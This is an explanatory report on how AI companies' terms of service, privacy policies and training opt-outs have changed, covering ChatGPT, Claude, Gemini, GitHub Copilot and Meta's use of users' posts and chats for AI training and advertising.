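# How stable have AI providers' data-use terms and training opt-outs been?

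## What do AI providers promise about people's data, and where is it written?

The companies behind AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use contracts, privacy policies and help pages to set out what they may do with anything people type, say or upload. These documents cover whether a company may train on user data, which means using people's conversations, files or posts to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that a model picks up general patterns from text and does not store the text as a database would. A provider can also keep a conversation on its servers without training on it.

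Many providers let people opt out of having their data used for training. How much opting out protects them depends on the exact wording of the providers' documents, which the providers have reserved the right to change.

### What can happen to one chat

When someone uploads a hospital letter to a chatbot and asks what it means, the provider has to process the letter to answer. Anything the provider does with the letter afterwards is a separate decision.

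AI providers usually store users' chats. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked the text from the account or needs the text for security or legal reasons. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit instead. The time a provider keeps data is called its retention period. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither the question nor the answer after it has replied.

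Staff may read users' chats. OpenAI says its employees and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, to deal with legal matters, and, if the user has not opted out, to improve its models. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge the answers and suggest better ones. It disconnects a chat from the user's account before an outside contractor sees it, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the original.

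The provider may also use the letter to personalise later answers. If the person asks for recipes next month, for example, the answer could take the diagnosis into account. This changes the answers that person gets but not the model's parameters. ChatGPT has a separate memory setting for it.

OpenAI's US policy also allows it to use personal data to choose which adverts people on its Free and Go plans see, subject to their settings. Its help page states that it does not share conversations with advertisers. These statements are compatible because a company can choose the adverts itself without sharing the chats. Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show adverts and promises to tell people clearly if that changes, but it has not promised never to use them for advertising.

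Finally, the provider may train on the letter. This could slightly affect the answers other people get, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both describe steps to remove personal details first. Refusing training stops this use but leaves most of the others in place. For example, OpenAI does not train on a "temporary chat" but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google does not train on their future chats unless they send feedback. It still holds those chats for 72 hours, and human reviewers may look at them to protect Google, its users or the public.

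### Why providers want real conversations

The companies say they train on users' data because real use exposes problems they would not otherwise see. OpenAI writes in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that shared content makes its models more accurate and better at solving users' specific problems, and improves their general capabilities and safety. Anthropic gave more specific reasons in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), when it began asking Claude users for their chats in August 2025. It said conversations would help its systems detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats by mistake, and coding sessions would help later models write code and reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group critical of the practice, accepts in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that AI tools generally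 become more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

None of these statements includes a figure for how much conversations add to training, so even readers who accept that conversations are useful can't tell how much a provider would lose by asking permission first.

### The documents and their force

The contract between a provider and an individual is usually called the terms of service or terms of use. Together with the privacy policy, it makes up the consumer terms, which govern individual accounts, whether free or paid. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, let the company use people's content to develop and improve its services. The terms also let people opt out of training, but the instructions are in a separate help article, which OpenAI can rewrite without amending the contract.

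A privacy policy describes what a company collects and why, often in more detail than the contract. OpenAI states in its Terms of Use that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms". Another clause makes the Terms the entire agreement between the company and the user, apart from terms for particular services. A user suing for breach of contract over a sentence in the privacy policy would have to overcome both clauses. Product notices, such as Google's for Gemini, supplement a general privacy policy. Help pages and blog posts are even less closely tied to the contract, although they are often the only place where a company explains its practice in plain language.

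A company's public statements can have legal consequences even outside the contract, because consumer-protection law can apply to deceptive statements wherever the company makes them. European data protection law also imposes duties that a contract cannot remove. But a promise in a consumer contract may entitle a user to little money if the company breaks it. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to individual arbitration, bar class actions, and cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the past 12 months' payments, as far as local law allows. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have a similar cap, based on six months' payments.

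Organisations, and developers who use a model through its programming interface (API), sign separate contracts called commercial terms. These normally include a data processing agreement, which sets out how the provider must handle personal data that the customer sends it. OpenAI (2025) makes its version part of the business contract. Under this agreement, OpenAI acts as a "data processor", a company that handles data on someone else's behalf, and agrees to follow only the customer's documented instructions, except where the law requires otherwise. For an individual's ChatGPT account, OpenAI is the "controller", the party that decides what the data is for. The business customer may also audit OpenAI at most once a year, at the customer's expense, but OpenAI may supply a summary of existing audit reports instead where the law permits.

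Google (2026) likewise tells organisations that use its Workspace office software that it is contractually committed not to train on their data without permission, and it names the relevant clause, "Training Restriction". Help pages for individuals seldom give such an exact reference.

Supplementary terms for particular products can override a provider's main contract. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* prevail wherever they conflict with its general terms. Under their section on "Covered Models", Anthropic may retain and review what customers send to any model it puts in that category, even if a separate agreement promises those customers zero data retention.

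### Who has to act, and who is left alone

The default is what happens to the data of someone who does nothing. Under an opt-in arrangement, the provider trains on a person's data only if they actively agree, while under an opt-out arrangement it trains on the data unless they refuse. Both give people a choice, so a company can truthfully describe either as user control, even though only the opt-out arrangement lets it train on the data of people who never open the settings page.

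OpenAI's page on model improvement, updated in March 2026, shows how the industry currently treats individuals and businesses differently. OpenAI may train on what individuals put into ChatGPT, Sora (its video service) and Operator (an agent that uses a web browser) unless they opt out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT's business plans or the API unless the organisation explicitly opts in. It invites API customers to share feedback, test data or their ordinary traffic, for a single project or a whole organisation, and lets them withdraw later. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* reports that all six US developers Jennifer King and her colleagues examined in 2025 trained on individuals' data by default.

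Consumer terms can apply to paying customers too. Anthropic's cover its paid Pro and Max plans. According to its index of policies, they also cover Claude Code, its programming tool, when someone uses it through one of those plans, while the commercial terms apply when someone uses it through the API. A freelance programmer on a Pro plan and a company employee using the API can therefore run the same software on similar code under opposite data-use defaults.

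### How the documents change

Providers include clauses in these documents that let them change the terms. These clauses differ a good deal in how much they restrain the company. The clearest contrast is between two Anthropic contracts, its consumer terms and its *Commercial Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Yes, unless the person opts out | Yes, unless the person opts out | No, unless the customer opts in |
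| Notice of new terms | 30 days if the change is materially adverse to the user; otherwise none | No fixed period; continued use counts as agreement | 30 days, except for changes that respond to new law |
| Data from before the change | Amendment clause sets no limit | Amendment clause sets no limit | Changes do not apply retroactively |

Under either consumer contract, the only remedy for a person who dislikes the new terms is to stop using the service. Anthropic's consumer contract guarantees 30 days' warning of an increase in the subscription price, but not of a change in what the company does with conversations. OpenAI's 30 days' notice applies to changes in its Terms of Use, but not to changes in its US privacy policy. For those, OpenAI undertakes only to post the new version with its date, unless the law requires more.

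A company's practice can differ from what these clauses allow, so each change should be examined individually. Five questions cover most of what matters, and Anthropic's August 2025 change is an example of how to apply them.

1. Did the change protect people more or less than before? Less, in this case. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a note for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms, described a move from opt-in to opt-out. For people who allowed training, the retention period also rose from 30 days to five years.
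2. What was the default? Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, and it required existing users to make a selection before they could continue past the deadline. The contract, however, permits training "unless you opt out".
3. How much notice did people get? About six weeks. Anthropic first set the date at September 28 and then moved it to October 8, far more warning than its contract required.
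4. Did it reach old data? A change that applies to data collected under earlier terms is a retroactive change. Anthropic limited this one to new or resumed chats. But in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* the company counts "the entire related conversation" as material it may use, so reopening an old chat would seem to bring its earlier messages in as well.
5. Did the company keep earlier refusals? Under the old terms people did not need to refuse, because silence was enough to keep ordinary chats out of training. That protection did not carry over, and everyone had to decide afresh.

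### Stable wording and stable practice

A change in a policy's wording may or may not reflect a change in what the company does. In December 2024, Anthropic rewrote part of its privacy policy on the legal grounds for using data. The company stated in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its public log of amendments, that the new wording did not reflect any change in its data processing.

A provider's practice can also change while its wording stays the same, which is harder to spot from outside. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with an exception for legal obligations, so a court order can lengthen the actual period without changing the promise. In an undated copy of its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI warned that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for some services. Under its Covered Models clause, Anthropic can similarly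 change how long it keeps a customer's data by adding a model to the category. Broad phrases such as "improve our services" also leave room for uses that nobody had in mind when the company wrote them.

A promise can also be so general that it stays true when the practice changes. Anthropic wrote in a summary of its July 2026 policy that its products had evolved but its commitments had not. One of those commitments was that people "can control whether" their conversations are used to improve its models. This was true both before the 2025 change, when Claude users had to opt in to training, and after it, when they had to opt out.

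## How have the terms of consumer AI assistants changed for individual users?

Most major chatbots now train on individuals' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). OpenAI has done so since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it has changed how people can opt out, what material the default covers and what else it does with that material. Anthropic did not train on Claude conversations by default until 2025. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, started training on individuals' sessions with its coding assistant in April 2026.

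### ChatGPT's opt-out, from a form to a switch

In ChatGPT's first months, people who did not want OpenAI to train on their chats had to fill in a form. The law firm Proskauer recalled in *OpenAI Eases Procedure to Opt Out of Inputs Being Used for Training* (2023) that it had pointed organisations worried about confidential material to the form.

On April 25, 2023, OpenAI added a switch to ChatGPT's settings that let users turn off their chat history. *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* presented it as easier than the form. When history was off, OpenAI did not train on new conversations, but they also did not appear in the sidebar where people return to earlier chats. OpenAI kept these conversations for 30 days, reviewed them only when it needed to check for abuse, and then permanently deleted them.

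Someone drafting a long document with ChatGPT over several weeks had to choose between being able to find the draft again and keeping it out of training.

On April 30, 2024, OpenAI began letting free and Plus users opt out of training without losing their chat history. They could do this by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone." The company also promised that earlier opt-outs would remain in effect, according to the announcement reproduced in BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* (2024).

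This was a clear gain for users, but OpenAI could have offered it sooner. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* pointed out that a privacy portal on OpenAI's website already let people opt out of training without losing their history. In an earlier article, Beebom had complained that ChatGPT's interface didn't mention the portal and that people could find it only through a help page. For about a year, then, people who didn't know about the portal had to give up their history to opt out.

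The default did not change. According to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, "Improve the model for everyone" is still on unless a Free, Plus or Pro user turns it off. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes reports from some users in September 2026 that the setting had turned itself back on.

### A stable training clause that covers more material

The sentence that permits OpenAI to train on conversations has hardly changed in three years, though other parts of its privacy policy have changed much more. OpenAI wrote in its *Privacy policy* (2023), dated June 23, that "we may use Content you provide us to improve our Services". It gave training ChatGPT's models as an example and linked to instructions for opting out. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), a general text that also contains disclosures for residents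 of US states. It is also in the US policy of May 2026 and in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated August 24.

| | June 2023 | June 2025 | May 2026 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as "Content" | Typed input, uploaded files, feedback | Prompts and uploads such as files, images and audio | Also video, characters made for Sora, data from connected services, and posts, comments and messages to other users |
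| Retention periods stated | None | Up to 30 days for temporary chats | 30 days for temporary chats and for chats the user deletes, with exceptions |
| Advertising | No sharing for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising" | Also no processing for "targeted advertising" | Personalised adverts on Free and Go plans; limited sharing for targeted advertising, with an opt-out |

The definition of "Content" matters most for training. OpenAI expanded the definition as it added features, and the existing permission automatically covered the new material. By 2026, the clause a user had accepted in 2023 could also apply to their videos, their messages to other users and data from other services they had connected to ChatGPT. The clause permits OpenAI to train on all of this, but it does not show how much of it the company uses.

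OpenAI's policy became more useful to readers on data retention. In 2023 it listed only the factors OpenAI would consider when deciding how long to keep data, so readers had to find specific retention periods in a blog post or help page.

OpenAI also changed its help page on model improvement again. In March 2026 it told users that models become more accurate when "you share your content with us". By August it had changed this phrase to "you allow your content to be used to train our models". The new wording suggests that users have made a decision, but the default was the same as before, and many users will not have made one.

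The August page also includes several rules that were missing from the March version:

- If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.
- OpenAI may use a person's conversations with its support service to improve its models if their training setting is on.
- A parent or guardian may control the training setting on a linked teenager's account.
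- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting for training on "full environments", the wider context in which the agent works. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor the privacy portal changes it.

Some of these rules may explain more fully what OpenAI was already doing. The company does not publish a list of changes with the page, so readers can't easily tell which practices are new.

By November 2026 OpenAI had another exception, for people in its "Trusted Access" programmes, which support more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these programmes, Daybreak, OpenAI may use what a person types to improve its models even when "Improve the model for everyone" is off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The exception affects few people, and OpenAI discloses it next to the instructions for the setting. But it covers everything a person does in a Daybreak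 session, while the rule on feedback applies only if they rate an answer.

### New uses for old ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has also found new uses, separate from training, for people's existing conversations. ChatGPT's memory previously carried over details that people asked it to remember. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI extended it so that ChatGPT could also draw on all their past conversations, according to the company's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Free accounts have a lighter version that provides continuity over a shorter period. People can turn the feature off.

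Advertising was a bigger departure from earlier terms. In 2023 OpenAI stated that it did not share personal information for cross-contextual behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their activity across different companies' sites and apps. By June 2025 its policy also ruled out processing personal data for "targeted advertising". Both were protective promises, meaning published statements that limit what a provider may do with people's data, but they relied on definitions in privacy law and so were narrower than a promise never to show adverts.

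OpenAI announced on January 16, 2026, that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. The test began on February 9 with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, according to a timeline in PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026). In late April, OpenAI also started showing adverts to people who were not logged in.

OpenAI emailed users about the adverts and the related changes to its privacy policy. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Privacy Policy Email Confirms ChatGPT Ads and New Features* reprints the email in full. OpenAI wrote that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers would receive overall figures, such as total views and clicks, but have no access to anyone's chats, memories or personal details. It said it would personalise adverts using "information that stays only on ChatGPT", such as the context of a person's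 chats and the adverts they had interacted with.

On April 30, 2026, OpenAI revised its US policy again. The revision let it receive information from advertisers, including what people had bought from them, to help measure and improve its adverts. OpenAI could also share limited data with marketing partners to promote its own products on other companies' sites. It acknowledged in the policy that some state laws call this "targeted advertising" or sharing for "cross-context behavioral advertising", both of which it had previously ruled out. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated policy tracker, recorded the reversal on May 1.

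OpenAI's email about the marketing change had the same date as the new policy, so people got little warning. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reported that the shared data included email addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. A spokesperson said that OpenAI was not sharing the content of chats. WIRED found the sharing turned on in both of the free accounts it checked, but did not find it turned on for paying users.

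PPC Land notes that two of OpenAI's January promises, never to sell data to advertisers and to keep conversations private from them, still literally hold. The phrase "information that stays only on ChatGPT" is harder to judge. Strictly, it describes where the information goes, so OpenAI could honour it while bringing in data from elsewhere. But many readers would have understood it to mean that OpenAI would choose adverts using only their activity on ChatGPT. That is no longer true in Europe, where, under the August policy, OpenAI uses information from advertisers to choose more relevant adverts.

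OpenAI made several smaller revisions to the US policy in the months after April:

- By May 2 it had added a statement that it does not use sensitive data to infer people's characteristics, according to ConductAtlas. The 2023 and 2025 policies contained a similar statement, so OpenAI seems to have dropped it and then restored it.
- On May 18 it let people who were not logged in refuse the marketing sharing through ChatGPT's settings, in addition to the existing link on its website.
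- On September 10 it disclosed that it collects Free and Go users' advertising history and interests. It also removed references to Sora and to Atlas, its web browser.

The September version still allows training unless the user opts out, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026).

The default for adverts is different in Europe, where the August policy says OpenAI needs consent from Free and Go users before it personalises their adverts. If they agree, it can use their past chats, including those from before adverts were introduced. Users who decline can accept generic adverts or choose a free version with no adverts but additional limits.

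OpenAI uses the context of the current chat, location, time of day and device type even for generic adverts. Its legal ground is legitimate interests, which in EU and UK data protection law lets a company process data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. OpenAI describes that interest as helping to "make powerful and safe AI accessible to everyone", with adverts paying for free access. In the United States, it told users they would get personalised adverts and could manage them in settings, so users who don't want them have to refuse them.

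### Claude's change of default

Anthropic's move from opt-in to opt-out was a simpler change and, for training, a larger one. Anthropic announced the new terms on August 28, 2025, and Wheeler wrote the next day that the revised privacy policy would take effect on September 25.

Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window and had until the extended deadline of October 8 to decide, but the new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them on the first day. New users saw the choice when they signed up.

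Anthropic extended the time it keeps chats from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training, saying this would better support model development and safety improvements. Users could not allow training and keep the shorter period. The five-year period also applies to feedback on Claude's answers. Users who allowed training could still exclude a conversation from future training by deleting it.

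Older chats stayed under the earlier rule unless a user reopened them. OpenAI's memory and advertising changes, by contrast, put existing conversations to new uses.

Wheeler noted that the same revision of the privacy policy also added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically. The company also cited a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society as it becomes more capable. That is a broad interest to weigh against one person's privacy, and it would be hard to name a use of data for AI research that it clearly rules out.

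By March 2026, Anthropic's help page on training listed exceptions to the user's choice. If Anthropic flags a conversation for safety review, it may use the conversation to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its acceptable-use rules, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic does not train on "incognito" chats, even if the user has allowed training. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the conversation, but includes data collected through its browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

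The next revision of Anthropic's privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It was the first version to provide for collecting biometric data, according to Clubic's French report *Anthropic change les règles pour Claude* (2026). Anthropic would collect this data only with consent. Some users would have to submit a selfie and a scan of a government identity document, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). How voluntary the consent is will depend on what happens to users who refuse. Constantin's report appeared on June 22, so users who followed the news had at least 16 days' notice.

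### Gemini and Microsoft's consumer Copilot

Google uses one setting to control both whether it saves a person's Gemini chats and whether it trains on them. On August 13, 2025, Google announced that it would rename this setting from "Gemini Apps Activity" to "Keep Activity". It also gave users 20 days' notice that, from September 2, it would use a sample of the files and other material they uploaded from then on to improve its services, if the setting was on. The setting stayed off for anyone who had already turned it off.

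The new name accurately describes storage, but it gives people little reason to expect that the setting also controls training. At the same time, Google introduced temporary chats, which it does not use for training, so people could protect a single conversation without changing the setting for all of them.

Under its 2026 notice for Gemini, Google still ties saving chats to training, as OpenAI did until 2024.

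In November 2025, Google also announced that Gemini Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, could now use information from a person's Gmail, Drive and Chat accounts, and it introduced the feature worldwide. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) treated the change as part of a broader move by large technology companies to collect more data for AI training. This access differs from training, however, because Gemini could read an email and include it in a report without Google ever using that email to adjust a model's parameters.

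Microsoft changed the terms for its consumer Copilot about 18 months after launching the assistant as Bing Chat. In August 2024 it announced that it would start training Copilot's models on consumers' data from Copilot, its search engine Bing and its news service MSN, so the plan covered more than conversations with the assistant. Microsoft promised to let people opt out before training began, but as with ChatGPT, it would use the data of anyone who didn't.

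### GitHub Copilot's individual plans

GitHub Copilot, a separate product from Microsoft's consumer assistant, suggests code and answers questions about it. On March 25, 2026, GitHub gave 30 days' notice that it would begin training on individuals' Copilot sessions. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans from April 24, but not to the Business and Enterprise plans, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. Heise's *Only with opt-out* reported that students and teachers who get Pro for free were also exempt.

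GitHub already had a setting that controlled whether it could collect this data to improve its products. If someone had turned it off, GitHub kept their choice and promised not to train on their data unless they opted in. Two people on the same plan could therefore have opposite defaults in May 2026, depending on whether they had turned off the old setting.

Besides questions and answers, the data includes, according to Heise, the code around the programmer's cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure, how the programmer moves through the project, and which suggestions they accept or change. It does not include GitHub discussions or issue reports.

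Many programmers keep unpublished work in private repositories. GitHub promises not to train on the contents of these repositories "at rest", meaning code that is sitting in storage. But if a programmer opens a private project and asks Copilot to repair a function, GitHub may train on the request, the code sent with it and the answer. Someone who relies on Copilot every day could gradually send GitHub a large part of a private project.

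Under GitHub's contract, users now grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence to use their inputs and Copilot's outputs to develop and train AI models, unless they opt out. GitHub promises that the opt-out also applies to its affiliates, and that it will not give the data to outside model providers for their own training. It reserves the option to extend the arrangement to more products.

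When someone opts out, GitHub stops collecting their data, but it does not promise in the notice to remove what it has already used. GitHub did not say whether it would train on sessions it had stored before April 24.

GitHub gave better evidence for its decision than most. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, chief product officer Mario Rodriguez said that tests with data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates, meaning programmers kept more of Copilot's suggestions. This supports the claim that data from real sessions is useful, but it does not show that GitHub needed to include people by default, because the tests did not compare the data it could get that way with data from volunteers.

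GitHub also justified its terms partly by pointing out that Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, had similar ones. Anthropic had reversed its own policy in August 2025, no more than seven months earlier. Some users who commented on GitHub's announcement objected that they could opt out only for their whole account, not for particular repositories. Others asked for a discount if GitHub was going to sell models that their work had improved.

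### Voice recordings and withdrawn choices

In all the cases above, users kept some way to opt out of training, even where the default or the exceptions became less favorable to them. Amazon and Meta each withdrew a choice about voice recordings in 2025.

A few models of Amazon's Echo smart speaker had a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". When it was on, the speaker transcribed speech itself and sent Amazon the text instead of the audio. In March 2025 Amazon emailed people who used the setting that it would stop working on March 28. The company said it was adding generative AI features to Alexa, the speakers' voice assistant, that relied on the processing power of its data centres. Owners could still tell Amazon not to save recordings after processing them, but they could no longer use Alexa without sending audio to the company.

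With the setting on, the device itself kept the audio in the owner's home. After Amazon removed the setting, owners had to rely on the company's promise about what it would do with the audio it received. The removal did not in itself turn anyone's recordings into training data.

Meta's change was more directly connected to product improvement. In April 2025 it told owners of its Ray-Ban smart glasses that they could no longer stop it from storing recordings of what they said to its assistant. Meta could keep the recordings for up to a year and use them to improve its products. Owners could still delete recordings in the app or turn off the voice assistant. But instead of refusing storage once, owners who wanted to use the assistant without Meta keeping their recordings now had to delete them repeatedly, and Meta would already have held each one for a time.

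Meta made another change in December 2025, when it began using people's interactions with its AI tools to personalise adverts and other content on Facebook and Instagram. The update excluded the European Union, the UK and South Korea. Naidu found that people in the United States and elsewhere had no way to opt out.

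## How did social networks turn users' existing posts into training data?

People who typed into ChatGPT or Claude at least knew they were using an AI system. People posted on Facebook, Instagram, X and LinkedIn mostly for friends, followers or employers, often years before ChatGPT existed. The companies later announced that they would train on these posts, and a single notice covered everything users had already posted.

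That makes social networks the clearest case of a retroactive change. When Anthropic changed its default in 2025, Claude users could keep an old conversation out of training by leaving it alone, whereas a social network can train on old posts that users leave alone. LinkedIn's plan for Europe covered data going back to 2003, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. IamExpat's *LinkedIn users in the Netherlands urged to block use of personal data* reported that Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, objected that people had shared this information without foreseeing such a use.

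The companies' main defence is that the posts were already public. This has some merit, because a stranger could read a public post from 2010 at any time. But people who made a post public were choosing who could read it, and they could not have considered a use nobody had told them about. Notices are also less effective for old posts than for chats. Someone who stopped using Facebook in 2012 will not see a message in the app and may no longer check the email address on the account.

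### Meta's first notice to Europeans

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started notifying Europeans on May 22, 2024, that it planned to train AI on their posts. By June 10 it had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails, according to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, a post on Meta's website (Fratta, 2024). Silicon Republic reported that Meta planned to start training on June 26, five weeks after the notifications began.

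The plan covered adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions. It left out accounts of Europeans under 18 and "private messages with friends and family". A private message to a shop could fall outside that second exclusion, because Fratta also wrote that Meta expected to use chats with businesses that run its AI.

Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal ground, so it did not ask for consent. EU and UK law gives people a right to object to processing on that ground, meaning they can demand that a company stop. Meta's notifications linked to an objection form, and the company promised to honour every European objection. If someone objected before training began, Meta would keep their data out of that round and all later ones. It did not promise to remove the data of people who objected afterwards.

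Meta paused the plan on June 14, after a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU. The DPC (2024) welcomed the decision. Meta called the pause "a step backwards for European innovation" and said it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being, because the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

### The restart in 2025

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with its plan. The archive and the default were the same as in 2024, but the plan now also covered the questions people asked Meta AI, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). People could object at any time, and Meta kept the objections it had received in 2024, so people who had already objected didn't have to do so again.

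Meta planned to begin training its AI on May 27. The Dutch privacy regulator told people to object by then, or Meta would automatically start using their texts, comments and photographs, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog urges Instagram users about Meta's AI plans* (2025).

The year's delay did make refusing easier. The DPC (2025) listed the changes it had obtained:

- The objection form was simpler, and it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
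- People had a longer notice period, and by the start of training the form had been open for more than a year.
- Meta told people how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which also kept them out of training.
- Meta updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering what the model produces.

Meta also updated its "Compatibility Assessment", a document on whether a new use of data fits the purpose for which the company first collected it. That is the central question for posts written long before generative AI existed, but the DPC did not describe Meta's answer in its statement.

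Meta and the DPC gave different accounts of the legal position. Meta wrote that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The DPC, which had asked for the board's opinion, described it as general criteria for regulators to use when they assess AI models, which would fall well short of approving one company's plan.

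### Countries without an objection form

Meta had already trained on public posts outside Europe, although its European announcements give the impression that it asks before training. Many people found out about the earlier training by accident.

At an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024, a senator asked Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, whether Meta had used Australian posts from as far back as 2007 for its AI products. She answered "we have not done that", according to RNZ's *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*. Another senator, David Shoebridge, then said that Meta had taken every public photo and text since 2007 unless people had consciously set their posts to private. Claybaugh replied "Correct", according to InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI*.

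Australians had no way to opt out, although Meta had offered one to Europeans three months earlier. They could protect their posts only by making them private. That hurts anyone who uses a public account to sell things or find work, and it doesn't affect models Meta has already trained.

The hearing also showed how little Meta's promise about minors covers. AAP's *Meta admits scraping Aussie data to train AI tools* reported that Claybaugh said Meta did not use data from the accounts of under-18s, but confirmed under questioning that it used photos of children that adults had posted publicly. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* reported that she could not confirm whether Meta separated posts people made before they turned 18 from their later ones. The archive goes back to 2007, so this could affect many people, including some who joined at 14 and may now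 be over 30.

### Chats with Meta AI

Meta's decision to use AI chats for adverts from December 2025 applied more to new conversations than to old posts. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), the new Facebook privacy policy covers prompts, answers, the actions people request and their feedback. It also covers what people tell Meta's AI about someone else, including messages and content that person had shared. If a friend pastes someone's private message into Meta AI and asks how to reply, Meta can collect that message. Meta's promise about private messages doesn't prevent this, and the person who wrote the message has no setting to stop it.

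In 2026 Meta went further and began using information from outside businesses to personalise its AI's answers. People can turn off a setting called "Activity from other businesses", but other companies will still send Meta the data, and Meta will still use it to train products, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*.

### Meta's plan for business websites

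In October 2026 Meta proposed commercial terms that would let it crawl, or automatically collect pages from, the websites of businesses that use its platforms. Its commercial terms at the time, dated March 6, 2024, had no clause on crawling. A separate contract for advertisers, dated August 22, 2025, let Meta crawl only advertisers' own sites, according to Kubicki (2026) in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*. The new terms applied to any business use of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp, so they would have covered a bakery that had a Facebook page but had never bought an advert.

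Under AI training terms that are now on pause, Meta could have sent automated tools to any site "associated with your products or services" and returned for updates. It could have created "test credentials", or accounts of its own, to reach pages behind a login, though it declined to say whether it would use these to get past paywalls. It could then have used what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*).

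News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), written on behalf of more than 2,000 American publications, interpreted the permission as covering every article on a publisher's site and articles that readers shared. The alliance also pointed to a clause that would have made publishers cover Meta's costs if a third party sued over the content. That content could include agency photographs or readers' comments that a newspaper had no right to hand over.

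A business could refuse the crawling clause only by giving up its business use of Meta's products, because the terms count continued use after notice of an update as agreement. ConductAtlas recorded this rule in the March 2024 terms, more than two years before Meta wrote the clause.

The plan lasted three weeks in public. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, an article for Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, gives the dates:

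- **October 15:** Nieman Lab reported on the new terms, which Meta intended to apply from October 30.
- **October 16:** Meta removed the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products".
- **October 23:** Meta moved the starting date to November 20.
- **October 28:** Meta said it would consult publishers first and might delay the terms again.
- **November 5:** Meta took down the preview of the terms and announced that they would not take effect on November 20.

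James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called the revised wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Removing "train" did not clearly rule out training, because Meta kept "develop" and "improve", and OpenAI has relied on a permission to "improve our Services" since 2023 to train ChatGPT's models. The limit to advertising and business products was a bigger change, but Meta did not define the phrase, which could include the AI agents it sells to businesses.

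Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the update was "not about scraping news sites". Its purpose was to collect accurate details of products for sale on other websites, for use in adverts and recommendations, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. Meta also said that it was only combining crawling language from several documents, and that its crawlers would behave as before. That could well be true, but the new terms would still have permitted much more than the old ones, and a business has no contractual right to hold Meta to the narrower practice.

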